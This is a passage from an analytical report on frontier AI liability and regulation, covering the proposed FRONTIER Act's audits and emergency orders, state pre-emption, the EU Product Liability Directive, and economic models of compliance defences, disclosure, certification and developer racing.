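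The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. License applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. If no applicant qualified, the largest developers would be subject only to the compliance audit.

### From a warning to an emergency order

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk in a model must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order may cover only part of that activity, such as access for certain users, and by default it also applies to modified versions of the model.

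The first order is provisional. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing it, but can skip this step if the danger is too close. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, when the Secretary issues a final order, or seven days after the decision on the developer's request for a hearing, whichever comes first. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. A developer that ignores an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

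This is the part of the bill that acts before anyone is harmed, which a lawsuit can do only through the threat of damages. But it applies to very few situations. The worm that cost the freight company money did millions of dollars of damage, far less than the $1 billion in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, so the IVO's referral and an emergency order might not have been available to stop the model that wrote the worm.

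### Pre-emption and ordinary tort law

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt, or displace, some state AI laws. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot would probably survive because they are voluntary.

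Ordinary tort law also remains in force on the most natural reading of the text. Section 9 lets states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and few laws are more general than negligence. The bill gives developers no immunity, cap or presumption of care. A state could even pass a liability law aimed at AI developers, as long as it added no duties in the three covered areas.

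The FRONTIER Act does not mention tort law by name, so defendants could argue that it blocks some tort claims. In 1992 the US Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from imposing any "requirement" about smoking and health on cigarette advertising. The Court held that the word could include duties enforced through lawsuits for damages, and some of the plaintiff's claims failed. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word and covers disclosure, so a developer might argue that a jury cannot hold it liable for failing to publish a warning about catastrophic risk. The clause protecting general laws is a strong answer to this argument, and the argument would not help against a claim that the developer released the model carelessly. Adding a sentence that preserves common-law claims would remove the ambiguity.

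According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and it had gone no further by September. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan has since proposed a different approach to state law. A summary Trahan issued on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. A court or official would have to decide which laws those are. For example, Illinois's audits look much like the federal ones, while California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than 72 hours.

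The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January, when Democrats will control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Some Democrats want to increase developers' liability. A House Democrat's draft, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. A federal law that requires audits without a liability shield is therefore a realistic prospect, but its final terms are undecided.

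The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where it conflicts with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to do this. Colorado had already replaced its act in May, before any court ruled on the suits against it, so the courts have not tested the administration's theory there.

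### The European Union's code and its liability directive

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". By default, a model falls into this second group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how they can do this.

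Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies with the act, whereas one that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission has said that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The code also calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

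None of this protects a signatory from a private lawsuit. Many such lawsuits fall under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage.

The directive helps claimants who cannot examine how the product works. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the claimant shows that the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The company can try to rebut the presumption in either case. The abandoned AI Liability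 Directive would have done something similar for negligence claims.

The freight company could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can and because it excludes property used solely for business. A patient injured when the same worm shut down a hospital's computers might have a claim. The criminal's part in the attack would not by itself excuse the developer, but the patient would still have to persuade a court that a model that could write the worm was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

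These rules change a developer's incentives to keep test records. In an American negligence case, a lawyer might worry that the records will be used to show what the developer knew. A European court can hold it against a developer if it withholds test results, but not if it never ran the tests. The second presumption may close that gap. If courts treat the AI Act's duty to evaluate models as a mandatory safety rule, which they have yet to decide, a developer that skipped the evaluation could face a presumption of defect. Breaching the voluntary code without breaching the act would probably not be enough.

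Disclosure gives a developer limited protection under this system. A developer that hands over its records avoids the first presumption, but the records may still prove the defect, and proof that it took great care is no defence. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this. A rival's published safety research reporting the same flaw would weaken that defence, because it would show that somebody could discover the flaw.

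### How a disclosure duty becomes a benchmark for care

A breach of a safety statute can count heavily in an American negligence case, but its effect varies by state. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if its breach caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to the kind of person it was designed to protect. New York courts can treat the breach as negligence in itself. Illinois courts treat it as evidence of negligence, which the defendant may rebut.

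A plaintiff would struggle to use a paperwork violation this way. If a developer posted its transparency report a week late, the delay almost certainly did not cause the freight company's loss. Breaking the framework is more serious. A developer that had promised to withhold any model able to write advanced worms, but released one, would have broken both its promise and the statute. It could still argue that the legislature was concerned with disasters on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and that the freight company's loss was of another kind.

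The framework could still matter even if the developer has not breached the statute, because jurors may consider what the developer thought a careful company should do and what its rivals do. When every large developer has to publish its safeguards, a plaintiff can point to a precaution that competitors take and the defendant does not. The law could therefore push a lagging company to catch up even if its customers never read the documents. It could also make a leading company hesitate to describe its best precautions as standard practice, in case a jury later holds it to them.

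Audits would strengthen the benchmark by showing whether a company kept its promises. A clean audit under Illinois law should help a developer show that it did, but a plaintiff could still argue that the promises were inadequate.

### Cost, fragmentation and incumbents

Companies complain that these laws cost money, and the cost is largest relative to spending for a company near the threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act cost $5 million. A developer that barely met the large tier's $1 billion threshold would be spending about $333 million a year on AI development, so the audit would add 1.5%. For a developer that barely met the top tier's threshold, it would add 0.15%. Neither increase looks ruinous, although staff time and delayed releases could cost more than the auditor's fee.

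One objection to regulation is that it protects incumbents, which already employ safety teams and lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which is consistent with their expecting to bear the burden more easily than new rivals. The rules themselves could also favour incumbents. The FRONTIER Act would have each framework incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices, which the largest companies have done most to establish. A newcomer with an unusual but safe method might have trouble convincing an auditor.

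The bill's tiers partly address this objection. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". A start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would not need an audit, and only the largest companies would pay for an IVO. These thresholds protect small developers much better than they protect a well-funded challenger, which could reach the $1 billion threshold while its revenue was still far below the leaders'.

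Both parties in Congress are considering a national rule because of the objection that state laws fragment regulation. A developer that operates nationwide has to file incident reports with different state offices by different deadlines, and more states may add their own requirements. The burden is modest so far because the three state laws are very similar. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours and has its framework audited yearly will meet most of their requirements. The burden would become serious if states began to require conflicting tests or safeguards.

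A single federal standard removes that risk but limits states' ability to experiment. Illinois was able to adopt audits after California and New York had dropped them, and other states can learn from the result. If Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act in time, that experiment would end before the first mandatory audit. The federal replacement would be stronger for the largest developers, since it adds a judgement on whether their safeguards are adequate. But a later Congress or a less interested Under Secretary could weaken it, and states could not fill the gap. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought even the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's floor would let states go further, but developers would still face some of the patchwork they want Congress to remove.

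## When a compliance defence improves safety, in economic theory

The audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer met a standard, but a developer that passed would still have to pay for harm that a court blamed on its carelessness. Under a compliance defence, it would owe nothing for that harm. Whether this strong form of liability shield reduces accidents depends on how much care the developer would have taken without it, which economists have a standard way of working out.

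### How liability affects care

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, describes a firm that can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. If the firm spends x, an accident happens with probability p(x) and causes harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimizes this total. It is usually not the safest level, because beyond some point further precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

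Suppose that an accident would do 1,000 of harm, in millions of dollars, and that a firm can choose between four levels of care.

| Care | Cost of care | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Light | 5 | 9% | 90 | 95 |
| Standard | 30 | 4% | 40 | 70 |
| High | 50 | 3% | 30 | 80 |

Standard care is best for society, and light care is barely better than none. A firm that never had to pay for accidents would take no care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, so its costs match society's and it chooses standard care.

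Under negligence, if the court requires standard care, the firm can spend 30 on that care and owe nothing more. Light care would cost it 95 and high care 50, so it again chooses standard care. A compliance defence adds nothing here, but only because courts make no mistakes, every victim sues and the firm can pay.

### When courts make mistakes

A jury may have to judge a technical decision years after the firm made it. Suppose juries always recognise no care and light care as negligent, but also find standard care negligent 60% of the time and high care 5% of the time. Standard care then costs the firm 30 plus 60% of the expected harm of 40, or 54. High care costs 50 plus 5% of 30, or 51.5. The firm therefore chooses high care, spending an extra 20 to prevent 10 of harm, and society's cost rises from 70 to 80.

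Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, explain why a firm might take too much or too little care. More care improves the firm's chance of winning in court and avoiding all damages, which encourages too much care. But a careless firm may also win, which encourages too little. They show that these effects need not cancel out, even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too harsh.

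The pressure towards too much care depends on how courts calculate damages. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which a negligent firm pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. A firm that took standard care when the jury wanted high care would then expect to pay 10 instead of 40. Its total cost with standard care would be 36, and it would have no reason to take more care. American courts do something similar when they make plaintiffs prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. The more strictly courts apply that requirement, the less they need a shield to prevent wasteful precautions.

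Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, work out which way a firm will err. In their notation, the firm adds care until

C′(x) = −A′(x)R(x) + A(x)q(x).

The left side is the cost of a little more care. On the right, A is the expected harm and R is the probability that a court will find the firm's care inadequate. The first term is what the firm saves by having fewer accidents to pay for. The second is what it saves by being less likely to be found liable, where q is how quickly R falls as care increases. If the firm is only slightly unsure of the legal standard, a little more care makes it nearly safe from liability, so q is large and the firm takes too much care. If it has almost no idea what a court will require, q is small and it takes too little.

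Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of slight uncertainty and genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty. Frontier AI in 2026 looks much more like genetic engineering did in 1987, because courts have decided so little about how much care a developer owes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that juries find the firm negligent 40% of the time however much care it takes. The firm's cost is then 40 with no care, 41 with light care, 46 with standard care and 62 with high care. It therefore takes no care, and the cost to society is 100.

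### Setting the standard for a shield

Suppose a firm that takes at least standard care can get a certificate that completely protects it from liability. Standard care then costs it 30, whatever a jury would have decided. When juries are too harsh on standard care, the certificate keeps the firm from overspending on high care. When verdicts have nothing to do with care, the certificate gives the firm a reason to take standard care, which costs it 30, rather than none, which costs it 40. In both cases society's cost falls to 70. This is the best theoretical argument for a compliance defence, and the gain is larger in the second case, which is probably closer to the position of AI developers.

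A compliance defence does not help if the only problem is that careless firms escape liability. Suppose that juries always clear firms that took standard care, but that victims can prove carelessness only a quarter of the time. With or without the defence, taking no care would cost the firm 25 and standard care would cost it 30, so the firm would take no care.

The result also depends on the shield's standard. If the state grants a certificate for light care, the firm spends 5 and stops. Its victims bear the expected harm of 90, so the total cost to society is 95, which is worse than the 80 when juries are too harsh. SB 3444 set no minimum level of safety, so a developer could have qualified for its protection with light care or less.

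Verifiers can make mistakes too. Suppose the state sets the shield at standard care but the verifier sometimes certifies a firm that took no care. The firm will still choose standard care unless it expects the verifier to make this mistake more than 70% of the time, because an uncertified careless firm faces expected damages of 100. A shield can therefore still lead a firm to take standard care when the verifier is fairly poor, if the firm can pay for all the harm it might do.

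A firm will also seek a voluntary certificate only if having one costs it less than going without. When juries are too harsh, the firm's cheapest option without a certificate costs 51.5, so it would accept one that required high care at a cost of 50. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. This gives some support to Ball's idea of offering a shield in exchange for a heightened standard of care. It also means that a legislature offering a shield for light care gives away far more than it needs to.

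### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, as with the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example. The table gives the firm's own costs when its assets are less than the harm of 1,000 and courts make no mistakes.

| Assets and rule | None | Light | Standard | High | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
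| 400, strict liability | 40 | 41 | 46 | 62 | None |
| 400, negligence | 40 | 41 | 30 | 50 | Standard |
| 200, strict liability | 20 | 23 | 38 | 56 | None |
| 200, negligence | 20 | 23 | 30 | 50 | None |

With assets of 400, the firm takes more care under negligence than under strict liability, much as that developer did. With assets of 200, it expects to lose only 20 by being careless, so it will not spend 30 on care under either rule.

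At these costs of care, strict liability produces standard care only if the firm has assets above 500, while negligence produces it only if the firm has assets above 300. If juries find standard care negligent 60% of the time, the negligence threshold rises to about 395. A shield brings it back to 300. A firm with assets of 350 would therefore take standard care with the shield and no care without it.

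The shield is useless to a firm with assets below 300, because earning it would cost more than the firm expects to lose in court. A shield is therefore worth least to a developer when the possible harm is very large relative to its assets. The verifier also has to be more accurate when a firm has limited assets. A firm with assets of 400 will take no care and hope to pass if the verifier passes careless firms more than 25% of the time. For a firm that can pay damages in full, that threshold is 70%.

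Catastrophic harm from AI could exceed any company's assets. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and argues that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Shavell writes that the threat of damages does least to encourage precautions that matter only in a disaster. Shavell's example is an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which would limit harm only if the core ruptured, when losses would far exceed what the owner could pay.

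Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks many precautions against AI catastrophes would also prevent smaller accidents. Examples include securing a model against theft, containing it during tests and monitoring what it does. If so, lawsuits over moderate harm also give some protection against catastrophes, and a shield that blocks those lawsuits will make catastrophes more likely unless it requires the same precautions. Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses. A developer that narrowly avoided a catastrophe would pay an amount reflecting the risk it took, while it still existed and had money. A shield covering the near miss could also remove that penalty.

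### Using regulation and liability together

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and direct regulation. Lawsuits are better when firms know more about their risks than the government does, while regulation is better when firms could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. The fourth consideration is administrative cost. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this favours negligence because courts examine a firm's care only after harm occurs. In the paper's example, if 100 firms took standard care, a court would have to examine about four of them, while a regulator might have to inspect them all.

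These considerations conflict for frontier AI. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. But paying for the harm could bankrupt them, and victims of something like the freight company's computer worm might never discover which model wrote it. In such mixed cases, using both is often best.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a numerical example with firms whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator cannot tell the firms apart, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Without lawsuits, it should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If each firm has assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, it should require only $70. That minimum affects only the least dangerous firms, whose accidents would cause less than about $13,000 of harm.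 The others spend more because they fear being sued.

A compliance defence would undo this arrangement. The most dangerous firm in Shavell's example would spend about $89 because of its potential liability. If meeting the $70 minimum protected it from lawsuits, it would spend only $70, and an accident would become more than six times as likely. When assets are only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, however, a defence would do no harm, because the best minimum is the full $86.12 and liability doesn't lead any firm to exceed it.

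Shavell's result depends on the regulator treating all firms alike. A verifier that examined each developer closely could demand more of the dangerous ones. This is a reason to base any shield on an IVO's judgement of a particular company rather than on a general rule, provided the IVO does vary its demands.

Kolstad and colleagues also recommend combining regulation with liability, but their reason is that firms are uncertain about the legal standard. A firm that knows the legal minimum also knows that no jury will accept less, so it raises its estimate of what a jury will require and takes more care. This helps when great uncertainty was making the firm careless, but makes things worse when slight uncertainty was already making it too careful. Where a minimum helps, the government should generally set it below the best level of care, because fear of liability will lead the firm to raise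 its care to that level.

This advice assumes that meeting the minimum does not protect the firm in court. If it did, the firm would do only the minimum. A legislature that designed a minimum to work alongside lawsuits therefore should not make compliance with it a defence without raising it. Congress could make this mistake if it later added a liability shield to the FRONTIER Act for any developer that met the minimum requirements for frameworks.

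### Disclosure duties and the incentive to investigate

In the examples so far, the firm knows its own risks, but a developer has to pay for the tests that reveal them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a duty to publish the results can make a firm less willing to run the tests.

Suppose a test is equally likely to find that a product is safe or dangerous. The firm earns 120 if customers know the product is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous, and 65 if they know nobody has tested it. If the firm must publish its results, it earns 70 on average when it tests, so the test is worth only 5 to the firm.

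If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good news and hide bad news. Customers will distrust a firm that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it found a danger or never looked. Suppose the firm earns 55 when it stays silent. Testing now earns it 120 half the time and 55 the other half, an average of 87.5, so the test is worth 32.5. A firm facing a testing cost of 20 would test under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure.

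Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more, some of which the public never sees. They reach the same conclusion under negligence. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because customers expect compensation for any harm and don't need to know the risk. Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In its model, sellers who can keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, so a duty to disclose is an improvement.

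The theory applies imperfectly to frontier AI. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms lose sales because their own customers fear being hurt, but many victims of an AI accident would never have bought anything from the developer. The developer might therefore lose fewer sales after bad news, which would weaken the effect. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that firms take enough care to avoid ever being found negligent, which leaves out a developer's fear that test results will become evidence. Shavell's 2002 work does consider that fear, with the example of a drug company that may decide not to look for a safer substitute because starting the search may create the only proof that it could have found one.

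Polinsky and Shavell write that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should clearly require disclosure too. In practice, regulators specify tests narrowly. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models, but California's SB 53 leaves developers some freedom to omit tests from their frameworks, including tests whose results they fear.

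### The objection that a shield narrows incentives

Weil objects that a liability shield gives a developer a reason to do only what is needed to qualify for it, whereas a developer that must pay for harm has a reason to reduce risk by any means worth the cost. Weil would prefer mandatory liability insurance, which would leave the developer liable.

Suppose the firm in the main example can spend a further 5 on a precaution that neither a verifier nor a jury would notice, such as giving engineers more time to follow up odd results. Under standard care, this precaution would cut the risk from 4% to 2.4%. If juries find standard care negligent 60% of the time, standard care plus the precaution costs the firm 49.4, compared with 51.5 for high care. The firm therefore takes the precaution, and society's cost is 59. With a shield for standard care, the firm spends 30 and skips the precaution, and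 society's cost is 70.

Weil is right about this case, but the firm takes the hidden precaution only because it fears a mistaken verdict. If juries always recognised standard care, the firm would skip the precaution even without a shield. As Shavell points out, negligence law encourages only care that courts can examine. A court can determine a driver's speed, but not how often the driver looked in the mirror. Strict liability encourages both kinds of care. A shield therefore weakens the incentive to take care most when it replaces strict liability, and only a little when it replaces a negligence rule that courts apply accurately.

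Defenders of shields can also reply that uncertain liability diverts effort from taking care to producing evidence of it. Shavell describes a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart but fears that a court won't believe it, so the doctor orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record. An AI developer might likewise run a test that a jury would understand instead of a less familiar one that would reveal more.

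The choice between a compliance defence and ordinary liability depends on whether a verifier or a jury judges risk better. A verifier that visits a developer while the work is under way should notice things that no jury could reconstruct from emails years later. But the verifier has to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a jury can penalise a developer for ignoring a danger the verifier never considered.

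A legislature could try to get both advantages by withdrawing the shield when a developer knew of a serious danger and did nothing about it. The rebuttable presumption in the 2025 version of SB 813 would have worked somewhat like this, since a plaintiff could have used an internal email to rebut it. Such an exception gives a certified developer a reason to deal with the dangers it knows about, but also a reason to avoid finding out about others, unless the certificate requires it to look.

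## When visible safety changes competition, in economic theory

The firm in the previous section's examples had no competitors. A real developer also risks losing customers to a rival that skips safety work and releases sooner. Supporters of disclosure say publicity reverses the pressure to do the same. Whether it does depends on how many customers a safe developer loses to a careless one.

### A game between two developers

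Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. If they act alike, each gets 50. Making a model safe costs a developer 20, while skipping the safety work brings expected losses of 25 from accidents and lawsuits. If only one developer does the work, it gets a share s of the market and its rival gets the rest. The table gives a developer's profit.

| | Rival is safe | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
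| **Developer is safe** | 30 | s − 20 |
| **Developer skips** | 75 − s | 25 |

If s is 30, a developer earns more by skipping safety whatever its rival does. Against a safe rival it earns 45 by skipping and 30 by being safe, and against a rival that skips it earns 25 by skipping and 10 by being safe. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both skip and earn 25 each, although they would earn 30 each if both were safe.

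Safety becomes the better choice once s exceeds 45. The safe developer only has to avoid losing too much of the market, so it can benefit without winning most of it. Suppose a developer without verified safety practices expects to pay an extra L in damages. The threshold falls to 45 − L, so if L is more than 15, both developers choose safety even when s is 30. Customer preference and liability can therefore substitute for each other. A legislature can increase L by reducing verified developers' liability or by increasing everyone else's.

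Verification can also raise s. If some customers, such as government agencies, buy only from verified developers and the rest still split 30 to 70, the safe developer's share passes 45% once those customers make up about 21% of the market. In reply to the objection that buyers may not care enough about certificates, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) similarly argues that market and policy conditions make certificates effective in other sectors.

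The losses of 25 include only what the developer itself would lose. If most victims were strangers who never sued, its expected losses might be only 15. Both developers would then earn more by skipping together than by being safe together, and a safe developer would need a share above 55. If expected losses were more than 40, both would choose safety even at s = 30. At that share, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when expected losses are between 20 and 40. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and a forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects that description. Much of the disagreement could be about how much a developer expects to lose in a disaster.

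Many of a developer's customers are businesses that build products on its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because the agencies don't pay it the full value of a safer model. A minimum standard increases safety, but a strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which would harm many people who are not customers.

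### Why a developer might disclose unprompted

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Hotz and Xiao credit Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with independently showing in 1981 that companies may have strong reasons to reveal their quality even when the law doesn't require it.

Suppose four developers have safety levels of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and customers will pay an amount equal to the safety level they expect. If all four stay silent, customers expect the average, 50. The developer at 80 gains by publishing its level. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer at 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer at 40 publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer its level from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

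If disclosure costs 15, the process stops early. The developer at 80 keeps 65 after paying to disclose, and the developer at 60 keeps 45, more than the 40 it would get by staying silent. The developer at 40 would keep only 25 by disclosing, less than the 30 customers will pay for a silent developer. The two least safe developers therefore stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why unravelling fails. Several of the assumptions behind unravelling are doubtful for frontier AI. Customers must be able to believe what developers publish, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that without audits, a careless developer can make much the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI models with aviation software,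 whose safety passengers cannot judge, and adds that even developers may find it very hard to measure how safe a system is. Customers can also infer less from a developer's silence if, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, the developer may not have run the tests.

Safety also has several dimensions. A model might be hard to misuse but prone to act without permission, and customers may disagree about which risk matters more. Hotz and Xiao show that when customers' preferences differ, even a high-quality company may choose not to disclose its quality, because disclosure can make customers more responsive to price and so intensify price competition.

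Customers also cannot easily check AI systems for themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking as a public good, because a company that tests a system pays the whole cost while everyone else shares the benefit. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring and models how it evolves between users and AI companies. Under the wrong incentives, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

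A disclosure duty would force the two silent developers in the example to publish, but it would take a verifier to make their statements believable.

### What certifiers choose to reveal

A certifier that sells certificates may not want to reveal much. Suppose one certifier can measure the four developers' levels exactly. If it publishes them, the most it can collect from a uniform fee is 60, for example by charging 20 to each of the three safest. If it instead gives every developer the same certificate, it reveals nothing about their levels. Customers will then pay the average of 50 for a certified model, and they may assume that a developer without a certificate is at 20. In that case, all four developers will pay up to 30 each, and the certifier can collect 120. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, shows that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier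 does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

Lizzeri's result is less worrying when developers can change their safety levels. A certificate that everyone receives gives developers no reason to improve, and *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that a certifier must reveal some information if it wants producers to invest in quality.

A pass-or-fail certificate can also attract more participants than exact scores. In the example where disclosure costs 15, suppose a certifier passes every developer at 40 or above. Customers pay 60 for a certified model, the average of the three that pass, so the developer at 40 keeps 45 and no longer prefers to stay silent. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show in *Coarse Grades* that the gain from wider participation can outweigh the lost detail. They contrast the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance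 met a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives its exact energy use. However, a developer at 40 gains nothing from improving to 60 under pass-or-fail certification, which is a drawback for a race to the top.

Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which supports Ball's preference for several private bodies. But competition creates a different problem if certifiers make mistakes and a developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer's true safety level is 50 and each honest certifier is equally likely to report 30 or 70. A single report averages 50. If the developer hires two certifiers and publishes only the better report, the published score averages 60, and with three it averages 65. Economists call this ratings shopping. Customers who know about it will discount every report, so a developer that hires only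 one certifier will look worse than it is.

Developers gain more from shopping among verifiers when the verifiers make larger errors, and those errors could be large for something as new as frontier AI. Requiring developers to disclose every assessment they commission would remove most of this gain. The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards such a requirement, because the government receives each IVO's report at the same time as the developer does.

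Stahl and Strausz (2017) find two disadvantages in making customers pay the verifier. When the seller pays, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide, but buyers learn nothing from other buyers' decisions not to purchase one. A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from keeping the market opaque. These points favour having the developer pay, provided that it cannot buy a good result.

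### Paying private regulators to look

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would require developers to hire a licensed private regulator. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, simulate such a market with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. A regulator that invests in good tests catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but its payoff is 1 lower than that of a regulator that doesn't invest and catches nobody. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before deciding whether to be safe, and a company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

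Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Companies operate safely when they face a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested. A lazy regulator invests nothing and breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to neglecting safety.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back if it later finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A good regulator now earns 0.2, while a lazy one ends up with nothing because companies exploit it. If a lazy regulator detects unsafe companies with probability p, the payment must exceed 1/(1 − p²) for investment to be worthwhile. This threshold is 1 if a lazy regulator never detects them and about 1.33 if it detects half.

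The best detection rate in the simulations was about 60%, because a higher rate also deterred companies from taking risks that society would want them to take. A government regulator with the same detection rate prevented more unsafe behaviour, but slowed companies down far more often when the risks were low. Bova and colleagues count the fewer unnecessary slowdowns as an advantage of private regulators. The advantage shrinks if companies don't bear most of the harm from an AI disaster, since overregulation then matters less.

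The FRONTIER Act's rule for revoking an IVO's licence resembles a vigilant incentive, because it penalises an IVO for what it missed. Both depend on the government discovering the mistake. With a catastrophic risk, the government might discover it only when the catastrophe happens. The simulation also leaves out ratings shopping, although Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably.

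### When rivals know how close they are

Verified information reaches competitors as well as customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

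A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

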